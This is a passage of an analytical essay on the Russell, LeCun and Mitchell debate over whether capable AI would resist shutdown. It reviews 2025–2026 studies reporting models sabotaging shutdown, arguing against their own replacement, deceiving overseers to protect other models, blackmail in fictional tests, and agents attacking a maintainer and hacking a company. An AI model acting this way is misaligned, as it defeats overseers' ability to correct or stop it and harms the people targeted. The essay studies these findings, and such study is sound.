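Bostrom's 2012 paper has a better example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday, in which case he doesn't care at all. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit called this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, and would presumably schedule any painful treatment for Tuesdays. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only this kind of skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.

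On that definition, the thesis is hard to deny but modest. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not which are easy to build in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people slide from this claim to a stronger one and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a good reply to Mitchell's claim that general intelligence "cannot exist" without values, but it doesn't address the more cautious claim that machines which know a great deal about people will usually turn out to share their values. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom makes an engineering prediction, which logic can't settle, that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values.

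### Brooks and the paper-clip machine

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) had made a claim much like Mitchell's in an essay on mistaken predictions about AI. He quoted a passage about a machine that invents incredible technologies to turn all the matter it can reach into paper clips, and left the author anonymous "as an act of generosity". The passage comes word for word from an answer Russell wrote for the website Edge in 2015.

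Brooks thought that no such program could exist "in any version of the real world". A program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal that people had given it would, he argued, understand the problems it was causing them. He also dismissed Russell's hope of proving mathematically that AI systems share human goals. People have lived with horses for thousands of years, he wrote, and "we had not a single theorem about horses". (The horses, admittedly, were never cleverer than their riders.)

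In the magazine article, Russell calls this the most explicit critique of the orthogonality thesis. He replies that such a program is not only possible but inevitable, given how Brooks sets up the case. If the best plan for reaching the machine's goal causes problems for people, the goal must have left out something people value. The machine may be well aware of these problems, but it won't see them as problems, because "they are none of its concern."

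Russell grants most of what Brooks literally said. Brooks argued that a very capable machine would have to understand the harm it was doing, and Russell replies that it could understand the harm and do it anyway. That is a strong answer if Brooks assumed that understanding the harm would make the machine stop. But "inevitable" applies only to a machine that already has a badly incomplete goal and pursues it to the limit. Brooks doubted that engineers would ever end up with such a machine, and Russell's argument doesn't address that doubt.

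The Edge answer also shows that Russell was closer to Mitchell than either of them suggested in 2019. He wrote there that a machine's decisions may be "ineffably stupid, in the eyes of an ordinary human", however well it maximizes. One of his reasons for optimism was that learning human values doesn't seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. He was therefore worried that nobody would have given superhuman machines a reason to act on what people want, not that the machines would be unable to work it out.

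### The Munk debate

Russell and Mitchell debated the matter on a podcast in February 2021. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), the motion called the pursuit of "true AI" one of the era's great existential risks. Russell spoke for the motion and Mitchell spoke against it.

The Computing Community Consortium, on whose council Mitchell served, published a report of the debate. In it, Russell compared AI that has a fixed objective to King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for and turned his food and family to gold. Mitchell replied that true AI was too far off to be a short-term existential risk, and that people should worry instead about surveillance, biased systems and systems that don't deserve the trust people put in them.

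Alex Flint, an independent researcher, gave a fuller account of Russell and Mitchell's disagreement in *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. She said a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call it superhuman. Russell replied by citing the orthogonality thesis and the difficulty of writing down everything people value.

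Flint thought Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the ability to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many different goals. Mitchell meant something closer to friendliness or helpfulness, which Flint compared to the rapport a person can have with a dog or a horse. Flint found both uses reasonable, since people might also hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it pursued one short-sighted goal very effectively. He wrote that, apart from the choice of word, the question is whether machines with Russell's kind of intelligence but not Mitchell's would threaten humanity's existence.

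Flint's point is helpful, because a machine doesn't become any safer when people stop calling it intelligent. But Flint goes too far in concluding that there was no real disagreement about the machines. In the op-ed, Mitchell predicts that nobody will build a machine with the flexible power Russell describes unless it also has common sense and values. That is a claim about what engineers can build, and whether it is true doesn't depend on the words people use.

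### Knowing and caring

A reader who commented on Flint's post identified a gap in Mitchell's argument. A capable AI might well distinguish what people mean by an instruction from what they say, but it wouldn't necessarily look for similar differences between its own programming and what its designers intended, and then correct them. Similarly, people sometimes discover that their parents hoped they would want something else in life, but don't change what they want.

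The coffee robot shows how the two abilities fit together. Suppose again that leaving the person alone is worth 0.98 to the robot, because of the 2 percent chance of shutdown, and that locking the door to the off switch makes the coffee certain. Let k be the probability, in the robot's estimate, that its owner would object to the locked door, and let w be the amount of reward it loses by doing something its owner objects to. Then

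value of locking the door = 1 − wk

Better understanding of people brings k closer to 1. But if w is 0, locking the door is worth 1 whatever k is, so a robot locks it even if it is certain that its owner would be furious. If w is 0.05, understanding changes what the robot does. A robot that thinks there is a 30 percent chance of an objection locks the door, because locking is worth 0.985, but one that is sure of the objection leaves it open, because locking is then worth only 0.95.

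Mitchell is therefore right that common sense would help a great deal. Designers who tried to list forbidden methods would have to think of the lock, the key and the wire, but a robot that understood people would need only a single penalty for doing what its owner would object to. The penalty would have to cover things the owner would object to if they knew about them, or the robot could lock the door without telling the owner. But someone would still have to make w larger than 0, however well the robot understood people.

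The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, question whether knowing what people want can be separated so neatly from caring about it. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a program assume that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but never that some things are more important than winning at Go. Both thoughts require it to look beyond the board. Russell's coffee robot likewise has to look beyond its errand to realize that it can't fetch coffee if it's dead. Müller and Cannon ask why a robot that can do this wouldn't also question whether its goal is worth pursuing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realize that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win.

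In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the Go program could consider any thought a person can, but wouldn't have to accept it. It would judge any other goal by its present one, just as the coffee robot would judge a rewrite of its objective. If utility just means winning games, the statement that killing everybody has negative utility is false, so an intelligent machine would reject it.

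The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paper-clip machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if the machine switched for that reason, its goal had always been to make paper clips only until something worthier came along.

Häggström's reply is effective against the claim that reflection must lead a machine to better goals, but partly by definition, and he leaves open which of the two goals a real machine would have. He concedes that people don't seem to know their own final goals and may not have any, and Mitchell expects a generally intelligent machine to be the same. He also leaves open some questions about moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants.

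### What does it take to fetch the coffee?

*Fetch The Coffee!*, an October 2019 LessWrong post, had already tried to defend LeCun better using similar ideas. It distinguishes two machines that Russell's example leads people to confuse.

The first is the "Javan Roomba", a wheeled robot with a cup holder whose programmers have settled nearly everything in advance. It might scald someone's ankle, but it can't do much other harm. The second is the "Promethean Servant", which can carry out requests that nobody trained it for, from fetching coffee to finding a cure for Alzheimer's. Told to fetch the coffee, it has to work out whose coffee, how much and when. It also has to know that freezing the coffee to avoid spills or downloading a picture of a cup wouldn't fulfill the request.

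According to the post, Russell's argument assumes that the servant gets all these questions right using general principles, then uses the same principles to conclude that killing somebody on the way is fine. The post treats this combination as suspicious. It suggests that building something generally intelligent without getting "at least some safeguards for free" may be harder than people expect. The servant would also have to be uncertain about what a request meant, and Russell himself recommended uncertainty as the safeguard.

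This argument is better than LeCun's remark about stupidity because it gives a reason safeguards might appear even if designers forget them. It also makes the main point of Mitchell's op-ed without relying on her claims about emotions and selfhood.

The commenters weren't persuaded. The best reply was that the servant's objective is some approximation of "satisfy requests" that its designers built in, not fetching coffee, and that the danger comes from the difference between that approximation and what the designers meant. The commenter wrote that the servant could fetch coffee impeccably and explain every step while engineering, in the basement, a new race of beings who constantly make easy requests. Its good behavior with coffee would then be poor evidence about its goal.

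Another reader imagined a coffee-delivery robot that learns from people's ratings. It learns to avoid spills because raters penalize them, but it doesn't learn to avoid killing people, because it never had a chance in training to deliver faster by killing someone. The post's author thought this robot was more like a badly tested self-driving car than a threat to humanity. That seems fair as long as the robot can do little besides deliver coffee.

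Turner also joined the discussion, some weeks before he published his theorems on power-seeking. He argued that Russell's conclusion follows for any agent that plans far ahead and has a good enough model of the real world. The post's author replied that this assumption was "doing a lot of work". By then they were mostly arguing about which kind of machine Russell had in mind, and the post deserves credit for raising that question. Its weak point is the word "principles". The servant would probably learn, without being separately taught, that a dead customer is a bad outcome of a coffee order, but it would not obviously care.

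### Language models that get the point

Large language models are much more like the Promethean Servant than the Javan Roomba. If someone asks a model to plan a coffee run for a meeting, it usually works out how much coffee to get and when, although nobody programmed the answers. If someone asks it how to restore preindustrial carbon dioxide levels, it doesn't recommend exterminating humanity.

Mitchell had expected this kind of understanding to be very hard to achieve. In a December 2022 column, quoted in the forum post *What does it mean to align AI with human values*, she called getting machines to grasp humanlike concepts "AI's most important open problem". Language models generally understand what a person is asking for, though one can still dispute whether their concepts are humanlike. This makes it less natural than it was in 2019 to imagine a superintelligence that takes every order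 literally.

The models also support part of her third step. Engineers don't insert a goal into them as a formula. As TurnTrout wrote in a note he later added to a post about *Human Compatible*, "Reward chisels circuits into the AI." If a model has goals, they developed during training along with its abilities, much as Mitchell said they would.

But the way companies make these models counts against her fourth step. A model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, which teaches it to continue a scam letter as readily as a nurse's advice. Companies then train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, which they would hardly need to do if good values came with understanding. People who download an open model can train it to stop refusing without removing its knowledge of what is harmful.

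The sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a mild example of the same gap between understanding what people want and acting on it. It praised bad business plans even though it could presumably have explained why such praise doesn't help their owners.

A more serious case is the hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026. LeCun said that OpenAI's agents had done what people asked of them, but it is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to break into another company's systems. Either the agents didn't understand this or they understood it and carried on, and LeCun's remark doesn't settle which. Mitchell could reply that the agents don't refute her claim because they aren't generally intelligent in her sense. But that would make her claim much less comforting, since it would mean that agents can break into a company's systems without general intelligence.

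## Do the AI systems built since 2019 support either side?

LeCun's fallback argument on Facebook was that the debate was premature. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous machine with real intelligence, "we are arguing about the sex of angels", a proverbial pointless question. On the Lex Fridman Podcast that August, he had said that such questions weren't really worth asking yet, but that as thought experiments they might help people understand their own ethical codes.

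Russell called this "a very weak argument". He replied that people can see the result would be a problem without knowing how a future system will get better at achieving its objective. LeCun returned to his point that AI systems were not autonomous and ran "with no regards to the objective" once engineers had trained them. He wrote that machines that devised new strategies existed only in games and simple simulations, and that they learned far too slowly to be practical in the real world. Russell doesn't respond to this in the surviving thread.

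Russell could have pointed to DeepMind's warehouse experiment, in which the program A2C learned to take a detour to a button that disabled its off switch. If the programmers had then stopped the training and the rewards, A2C would have kept taking the detour because it had already learned to. Training a machine in advance doesn't protect against bad behavior it learns during that training. But LeCun was right that a program as simple as A2C couldn't have worked out a new plan if somebody had replaced the button with a lock.

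### Traffic accidents and asteroids

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both of New York University, made a similar point in *Rebooting AI*, which came out a few weeks before Russell's book. They argued that AI needed common sense and deep understanding, and that people who built it wisely wouldn't have to worry about machine overlords. They wrote that robots still struggled with doorknobs and that Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles. Worrying about superintelligence, they said, was "as if people in the fourteenth century were worrying about traffic accidents" when better hygiene might have helped them much more. The Next Web quoted the book in its report on the thread.

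The comparison depends on how far away the danger is, since cars were still about five hundred years away in the fourteenth century. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Davis said he would be surprised if AI reached human ability across the board within 50 years, and he put the chance of autonomous AI becoming one of humanity's major problems within 200 years at less than 1 in 100. He thought it wasn't very hard to design a robot that can't stop people from turning it off, except when the designer is malicious or the machine is too disruptive to turn off, such as one running a power grid. He also thought Russell and others overrated what intelligence can do, and said that Neolithic villagers could kill a genius from 2019.

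Davis also said what would change his mind, which few others in the dispute did. One thing was startling progress in understanding, such as a program that could read a simple story or watch a film and answer questions about it. AI models now do this routinely. The other was a discovery that certain types of AI inherently pursue their own purposes single-mindedly, which he thought "wildly unlikely" but not unimaginable.

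Russell used an asteroid analogy against Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, and it also works against Marcus and Davis. Russell argued that the right time to start depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive, and nobody knew how long a solution for AI would take. He also thought Ng's comparison was wrong, because AI researchers were already spending huge sums on making machines more capable. He likened them to people planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

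The asteroid comparison is a good answer to anyone who says the danger is distant, but a weaker one to LeCun, who complained that nobody could describe the machine. Astronomers know what an asteroid is and can calculate its path, whereas researchers in 2019 could only guess at the design of the machine they had to prepare for.

The safety research done by 2019 has proved partly useful. In 2017, DeepMind used its warehouse environment to test for the kind of behavior that researchers now look for in language models, so the early theorists knew what to watch for. The off-switch game has been less useful, because nobody knows how to give a large neural network the kind of uncertainty it assumes.

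### How autonomous are today's agents?

LeCun's description of AI in 2019 no longer fits. Engineers still train a language model in advance, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while it works. But a model acting as an agent can write a plan, try it, read the error message and try something else. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write code and run experiments for AI companies, and one that runs a profitable shop in an office. It also describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintained a software library, to force him to reverse his decision to reject its code.

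In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun said that current systems still don't come close to humans and animals in understanding the physical world or in planning. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he expects people to remain their boss, much as professors can direct students who are smarter than they are.

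He may be right about the physical world, but an agent doesn't need to understand how coffee spills to do harm through a computer. Researchers also don't need to wait for human-level machines to investigate the dispute, because they can now put an agent in the coffee robot's position and watch what it does.

### A shutdown in the middle of a math test

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested whether AI models would resist being shut down. A model worked through a series of math problems and then learned that asking for the next one would shut down the machine it was running on. Palisade found that OpenAI's model o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after being told to allow it.

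Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, looked for the cause. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro in which the shutdown comes before the model has handed in its answers, so complying means failing the task. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if Gemini went straight on to the next problem and let the shutdown happen.

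| Instructions to Gemini | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, and allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

The 7 percent figure makes Gemini seem more resistant to shutdown than it was. In many of the other runs, it only tried to save its work or submit its answers early, though in some it tried to interfere with the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs in each of the last three conditions.

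Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models resisted shutdown because the user had asked for two incompatible things without making clear which mattered more. In a third of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply with the original instructions, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With an instruction to allow shutdown, there were far fewer failures, and the same possibility came up in 89 percent of them. If they are right, the test gives little evidence of an innate survival drive.

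Russell, however, had expected a machine to resist shutdown because it had a task to finish, not because of an innate survival drive. Whenever Gemini failed to comply with an instruction to allow shutdown, its output gave much the same reason, that it had to finish its task or at least avoid losing its progress.

A reader of Google DeepMind's analysis made a similar objection. The reader thought that the models recognize that avoiding shutdown would help them but, for now, give more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing two possibilities. A model may reason that a shutdown would stop its current task, which fits the results, or training may have given it a general tendency to preserve itself, for which this test provides no evidence. The reader answered that people had been worried about the first possibility all along, since the same reasoning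 applies to so many tasks.

The reader described the theory correctly. The ambiguity explains why Gemini could put the math first, but its reason for avoiding shutdown was still the math.

The same results also support LeCun. The first of his five points was that a robot's self-preservation ends once it has brought the coffee, and the models did not resist shutdown after submitting their answers. He also said that simple terms in the objective would prevent the behavior, and one clear instruction prevented it here. An instruction isn't part of the objective a model was trained on, but this one served the same purpose as a safeguard term.

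The wording of the instruction mattered, though. Palisade clarified its own instructions and still saw some resistance, and the DeepMind researchers confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs. They had improved theirs after watching Gemini fail, which is how LeCun expects engineers to work and is safe in a simulation. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out rare resistance. A model that resisted 3 times in 1,000 would still get through 1,000 runs without a failure about 5 percent of the time, and companies run popular models far more often than that. The reader also noted that an instruction about shutdown covers only shutdown, so a model might still finish its task by doing something else that nobody thought to forbid, as in the example of the coffee robot and the locked door.

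### Would a model recommend its own replacement?

In the math test, a model has an unfinished task to protect. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) removed that task in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave each model test scores for an AI system that a company already uses and for a possible successor that scored slightly better on average, then asked whether the company should switch.

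Each model answered every question twice, once as the system in use and once as its successor. The scores were the same both times, so a consistent adviser would give the same recommendation. Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model argued for keeping the old system when it was the old system and for switching when it was the new one. They call this the self-preservation rate.

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had a rate above 40 percent. Rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of xAI's Grok 4. More capable models didn't reliably have lower rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 percent, up from 20.3 percent for GPT-5.1. Models playing the old system often brought up switching costs and operational risks that the scenario didn't mention, but they dismissed the same costs as negligible when playing the successor.

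Part of this may be ordinary advocacy. A model told that it is the candidate for a job may simply argue for the candidate, as a lawyer would. Migliarini and colleagues tested this by having the models judge the same pairs as outsiders. The verdicts the models gave as outsiders mostly agreed with those they gave as the successor. In the models with the highest rates, they agreed weakly or not at all with those given as the old system, so those models were distorting their judgment mainly when they faced replacement. But the bias was most common when the successor was less than two points better. In the one model for which the researchers plot the verdicts by size of gap, the outsider usually preferred to keep the old system in such close cases, so the successor was the one overselling itself.

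Instructions helped less than they had in the math test. Telling one Qwen model to accept replacement lowered its rate from 76.6 to 32.1 percent. The same instruction lowered the rate of a version that reasons at length before answering from 33.2 to 3.2 percent. Longer reasoning generally reduced the bias, but it also makes a model more likely to notice that it is being tested. When the researchers told both versions that this was an evaluation, the reasoning version's rate dropped to 19.7 percent, while the other's barely changed.

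A low rate isn't always good either. In a further test with the real names and published scores of current models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any challenger, including weaker ones. That might reassure people who worry that AI systems will resist being switched off, but accepting a weaker replacement is poor advice to a company choosing software.

Migliarini and colleagues present the bias as what instrumental convergence predicts, but Russell's argument doesn't clearly predict it. Suppose the coffee robot delivers the coffee 98 percent of the time and a new robot would do so 99 percent of the time. If the robot's objective is that the coffee arrives, being replaced raises its expected reward from 0.98 to 0.99, so it should favor replacement. It would resist only if its objective were to bring the coffee itself, or if it expected its successor to have a different objective.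 The models in this test had no errand to finish, and the successor would have done the same work slightly better, so their bias probably didn't come from a calculation like the coffee robot's.

### Machines that protect other machines

A study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz is even harder to explain in Russell's terms. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the researchers gave seven leading models routine jobs at a fictional company, such as grading another model's work. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, but all seven tried to at least some of the time, usually by deceiving the people in charge. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead, calling the shutdown unethical and saying the other model deserved an appeal.

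A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee gains nothing by saving a dishwasher from shutdown. It might protect a machine that helped it with its work, but the models also protected other models that had been uncooperative, though less often. They also treated their own shutdown differently when they knew of another model. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 1 percent of runs when it was alone and in 31 percent when it knew of another model.

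Dawn Song, who led the study, told Kahn that the team doesn't know why this happens. The team's possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, and safety training that taught models to avoid harm too broadly. It doesn't exclude a real motive to preserve other models. Fortune (2026) quoted the researchers as suggesting "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". That interpretation reads a lot into the behavior, since the models may be acting out a story and people have written many stories about refusing to betray a colleague.

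### Drives that come from human text

Nobody on either side of the 2019 thread suggested that a machine might try to survive because it had learned from people who do. But language models learn from the writing of people who were afraid of dying and who wrote many stories about computers that refuse to be turned off.

In tests that Anthropic reported in 2025, models from several companies resorted to blackmail in a fictional office to avoid being shut down. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as tracing the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic says that newer models no longer resort to it. Boudry had already given a similar explanation, calling such behavior storytelling.

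If Anthropic is right, the argument about evolution in Zador and LeCun's essay fails for a reason that Russell hadn't thought of either. Zador and LeCun were correct that machines haven't been through natural selection, but people have, and they wrote down the fears it gave them. A machine trained on that writing can acquire the results of evolution. Two likely sources are the stories about HAL and Skynet, both of which the essay mentions.

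Anthropic reports that training on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably made its models behave better, even though the stories were nothing like the tests. It also reports that explaining to a model why some actions are better than others often worked better than only showing it good behavior. The success of the good stories is some evidence that stories about badly behaved AIs were to blame for the bad behavior, but it doesn't prove it. Good stories might also restrain a model that had worked out for itself that shutdown would stop its task.

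The Next Web (2026) wrote that, on one reading, the blackmail was simple pattern-matching and not mysterious in the way a machine with real goals would be. Even on that reading, a model that copies a blackmailer while it has access to someone's real email would still send the threat.

The cause of self-preserving behavior matters to anyone trying to prevent it. If models copy it from stories, companies can change the training data. But that won't be enough if models work out from their goals that they should preserve themselves, because a capable planner can reach that conclusion without having seen such stories.

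### Training to finish the job

Companies also train their agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, which may teach the agents to get around any obstacle, as it taught A2C to avoid its off switch. A language model that was rewarded for getting around thousands of error messages might try to get around a shutdown notice too.

According to Kahn, Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage depended largely on prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without such language, which companies almost never use, the risk fell to almost nothing. Song answered that her team's prompts contained no such language. A prompt that stresses a goal could bring out either a habit of finishing jobs or deliberate reasoning about the goal, so the result doesn't show which of the two was at work.

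Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of simulated runs as coding and research agents. They attribute many of these cases to "overeagerness", which made the models pursue their goals too hard and play a role too fully. The rate dropped close to zero when they made the simulations more realistic and removed details that nudged the models toward misbehaving.

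These low figures are probably a better guide to ordinary use than the 77.7 percent for Grok or the 93 percent of runs in which Gemini didn't comply at once. Lynch and colleagues warn that they found their examples by deliberately searching for failures, often adjusting the details to suit a particular model. They add that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. It might behave well because it treats the situation as monitored, or badly because it treats the situation as a game, so the results could be wrong in either direction. The models' written explanations of their actions may also not give the real cause.

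No single explanation covers all the results. Gemini's behavior in the math test looks like goal-directed reasoning under unclear instructions, perhaps driven by a trained habit of finishing tasks. The loyalty to other models looks much more like imitation, or like safety training that affected cases it wasn't meant for. Russell was right that a machine can resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, but several of these machines seem to have resisted for reasons he didn't predict. The reader who debated the DeepMind researchers expects the kind of reason Russell predicted to grow stronger as companies reward agents for longer and longer tasks. If so, the fairly reassuring results of 2025 and 2026 may not last.

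### Bengio's machine without goals

Bengio has changed his view more since 2019 than anyone else in the thread. At the time he thought research on the problem should begin, but he assured another commenter that machines beyond human control were "not for tomorrow". He also told LeCun that they both saw the real issues as quite different from the Terminator scenarios in the media. He changed his mind in 2023 and made the danger his main subject. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he named self-preservation and deception among the risks of AI agents. In his 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, he said that advanced AIs sometimes "cheat, lie, hack computers and try to escape our control" despite their training.

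In 2019 Bengio liked Russell's idea of making a machine uncertain about its goals, but he now proposes a machine with no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a paper by Bengio and colleagues, calls it Scientist AI. It would try to explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, but it wouldn't act. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared it to a weather model, which predicts rain but has no preference about whether it rains. Bengio told him that its core would be a predictor trained without reinforcement learning, and that changing the training objective and how the data is processed could make it honest.

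He wants it to understand the world "rather than trying to imitate or please us". Today's chatbots learn to imitate and please people, so his design would remove two likely sources of bad behavior. It would also remove the coffee robot's reason to stay on if training scores each answer only for its accuracy, because the machine then gains nothing by staying on to give the next one. It would gain something if training rewarded the total number of correct answers over its lifetime.

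But people want agents that can do things such as fetch coffee, which a machine that only makes predictions can't do. Bengio therefore suggests using such a machine to monitor other AIs and block their dangerous actions. For instance, if it estimated a 30 percent chance that a robot's plan would hurt someone, a fixed rule would stop the plan. He told Wiblin that the idea was more compatible with agency than he had made it sound in earlier presentations.

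Bengio's monitor is close to LeCun's 2019 suggestion that one AI could set another's objective, and Bengio's own objection to fixed judges applies to it. The monitor would have to be far more reliable than the discriminator in a GAN, and Bengio's case depends on whether training for honesty can make it that reliable.

### LeCun's new reason to worry

Bengio and LeCun argued on Facebook again in February 2026. This time LeCun called language models unsafe because they have no objectives and imitate people.

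In 2019 LeCun found it reassuring that AI systems worked without regard to an objective. He now thinks a machine can be dangerous because it has no objective. These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a photo labeler without goals can only label photos, while a language model without goals can write almost anything a person might write, including a threat. But LeCun has still given up an important assumption in his replies to Russell, that a dangerous machine would have a badly chosen objective, which people could improve, update or police.

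LeCun and Bengio therefore agree that imitating people is a problem, but Bengio wants to remove the machine's goals, while LeCun wants to give it explicit goals with guardrails around them. Brown University reported in April 2026 that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion to develop the world models that his design needs. If the company succeeds, its machines will resemble Russell's coffee robot much more closely than any chatbot does.
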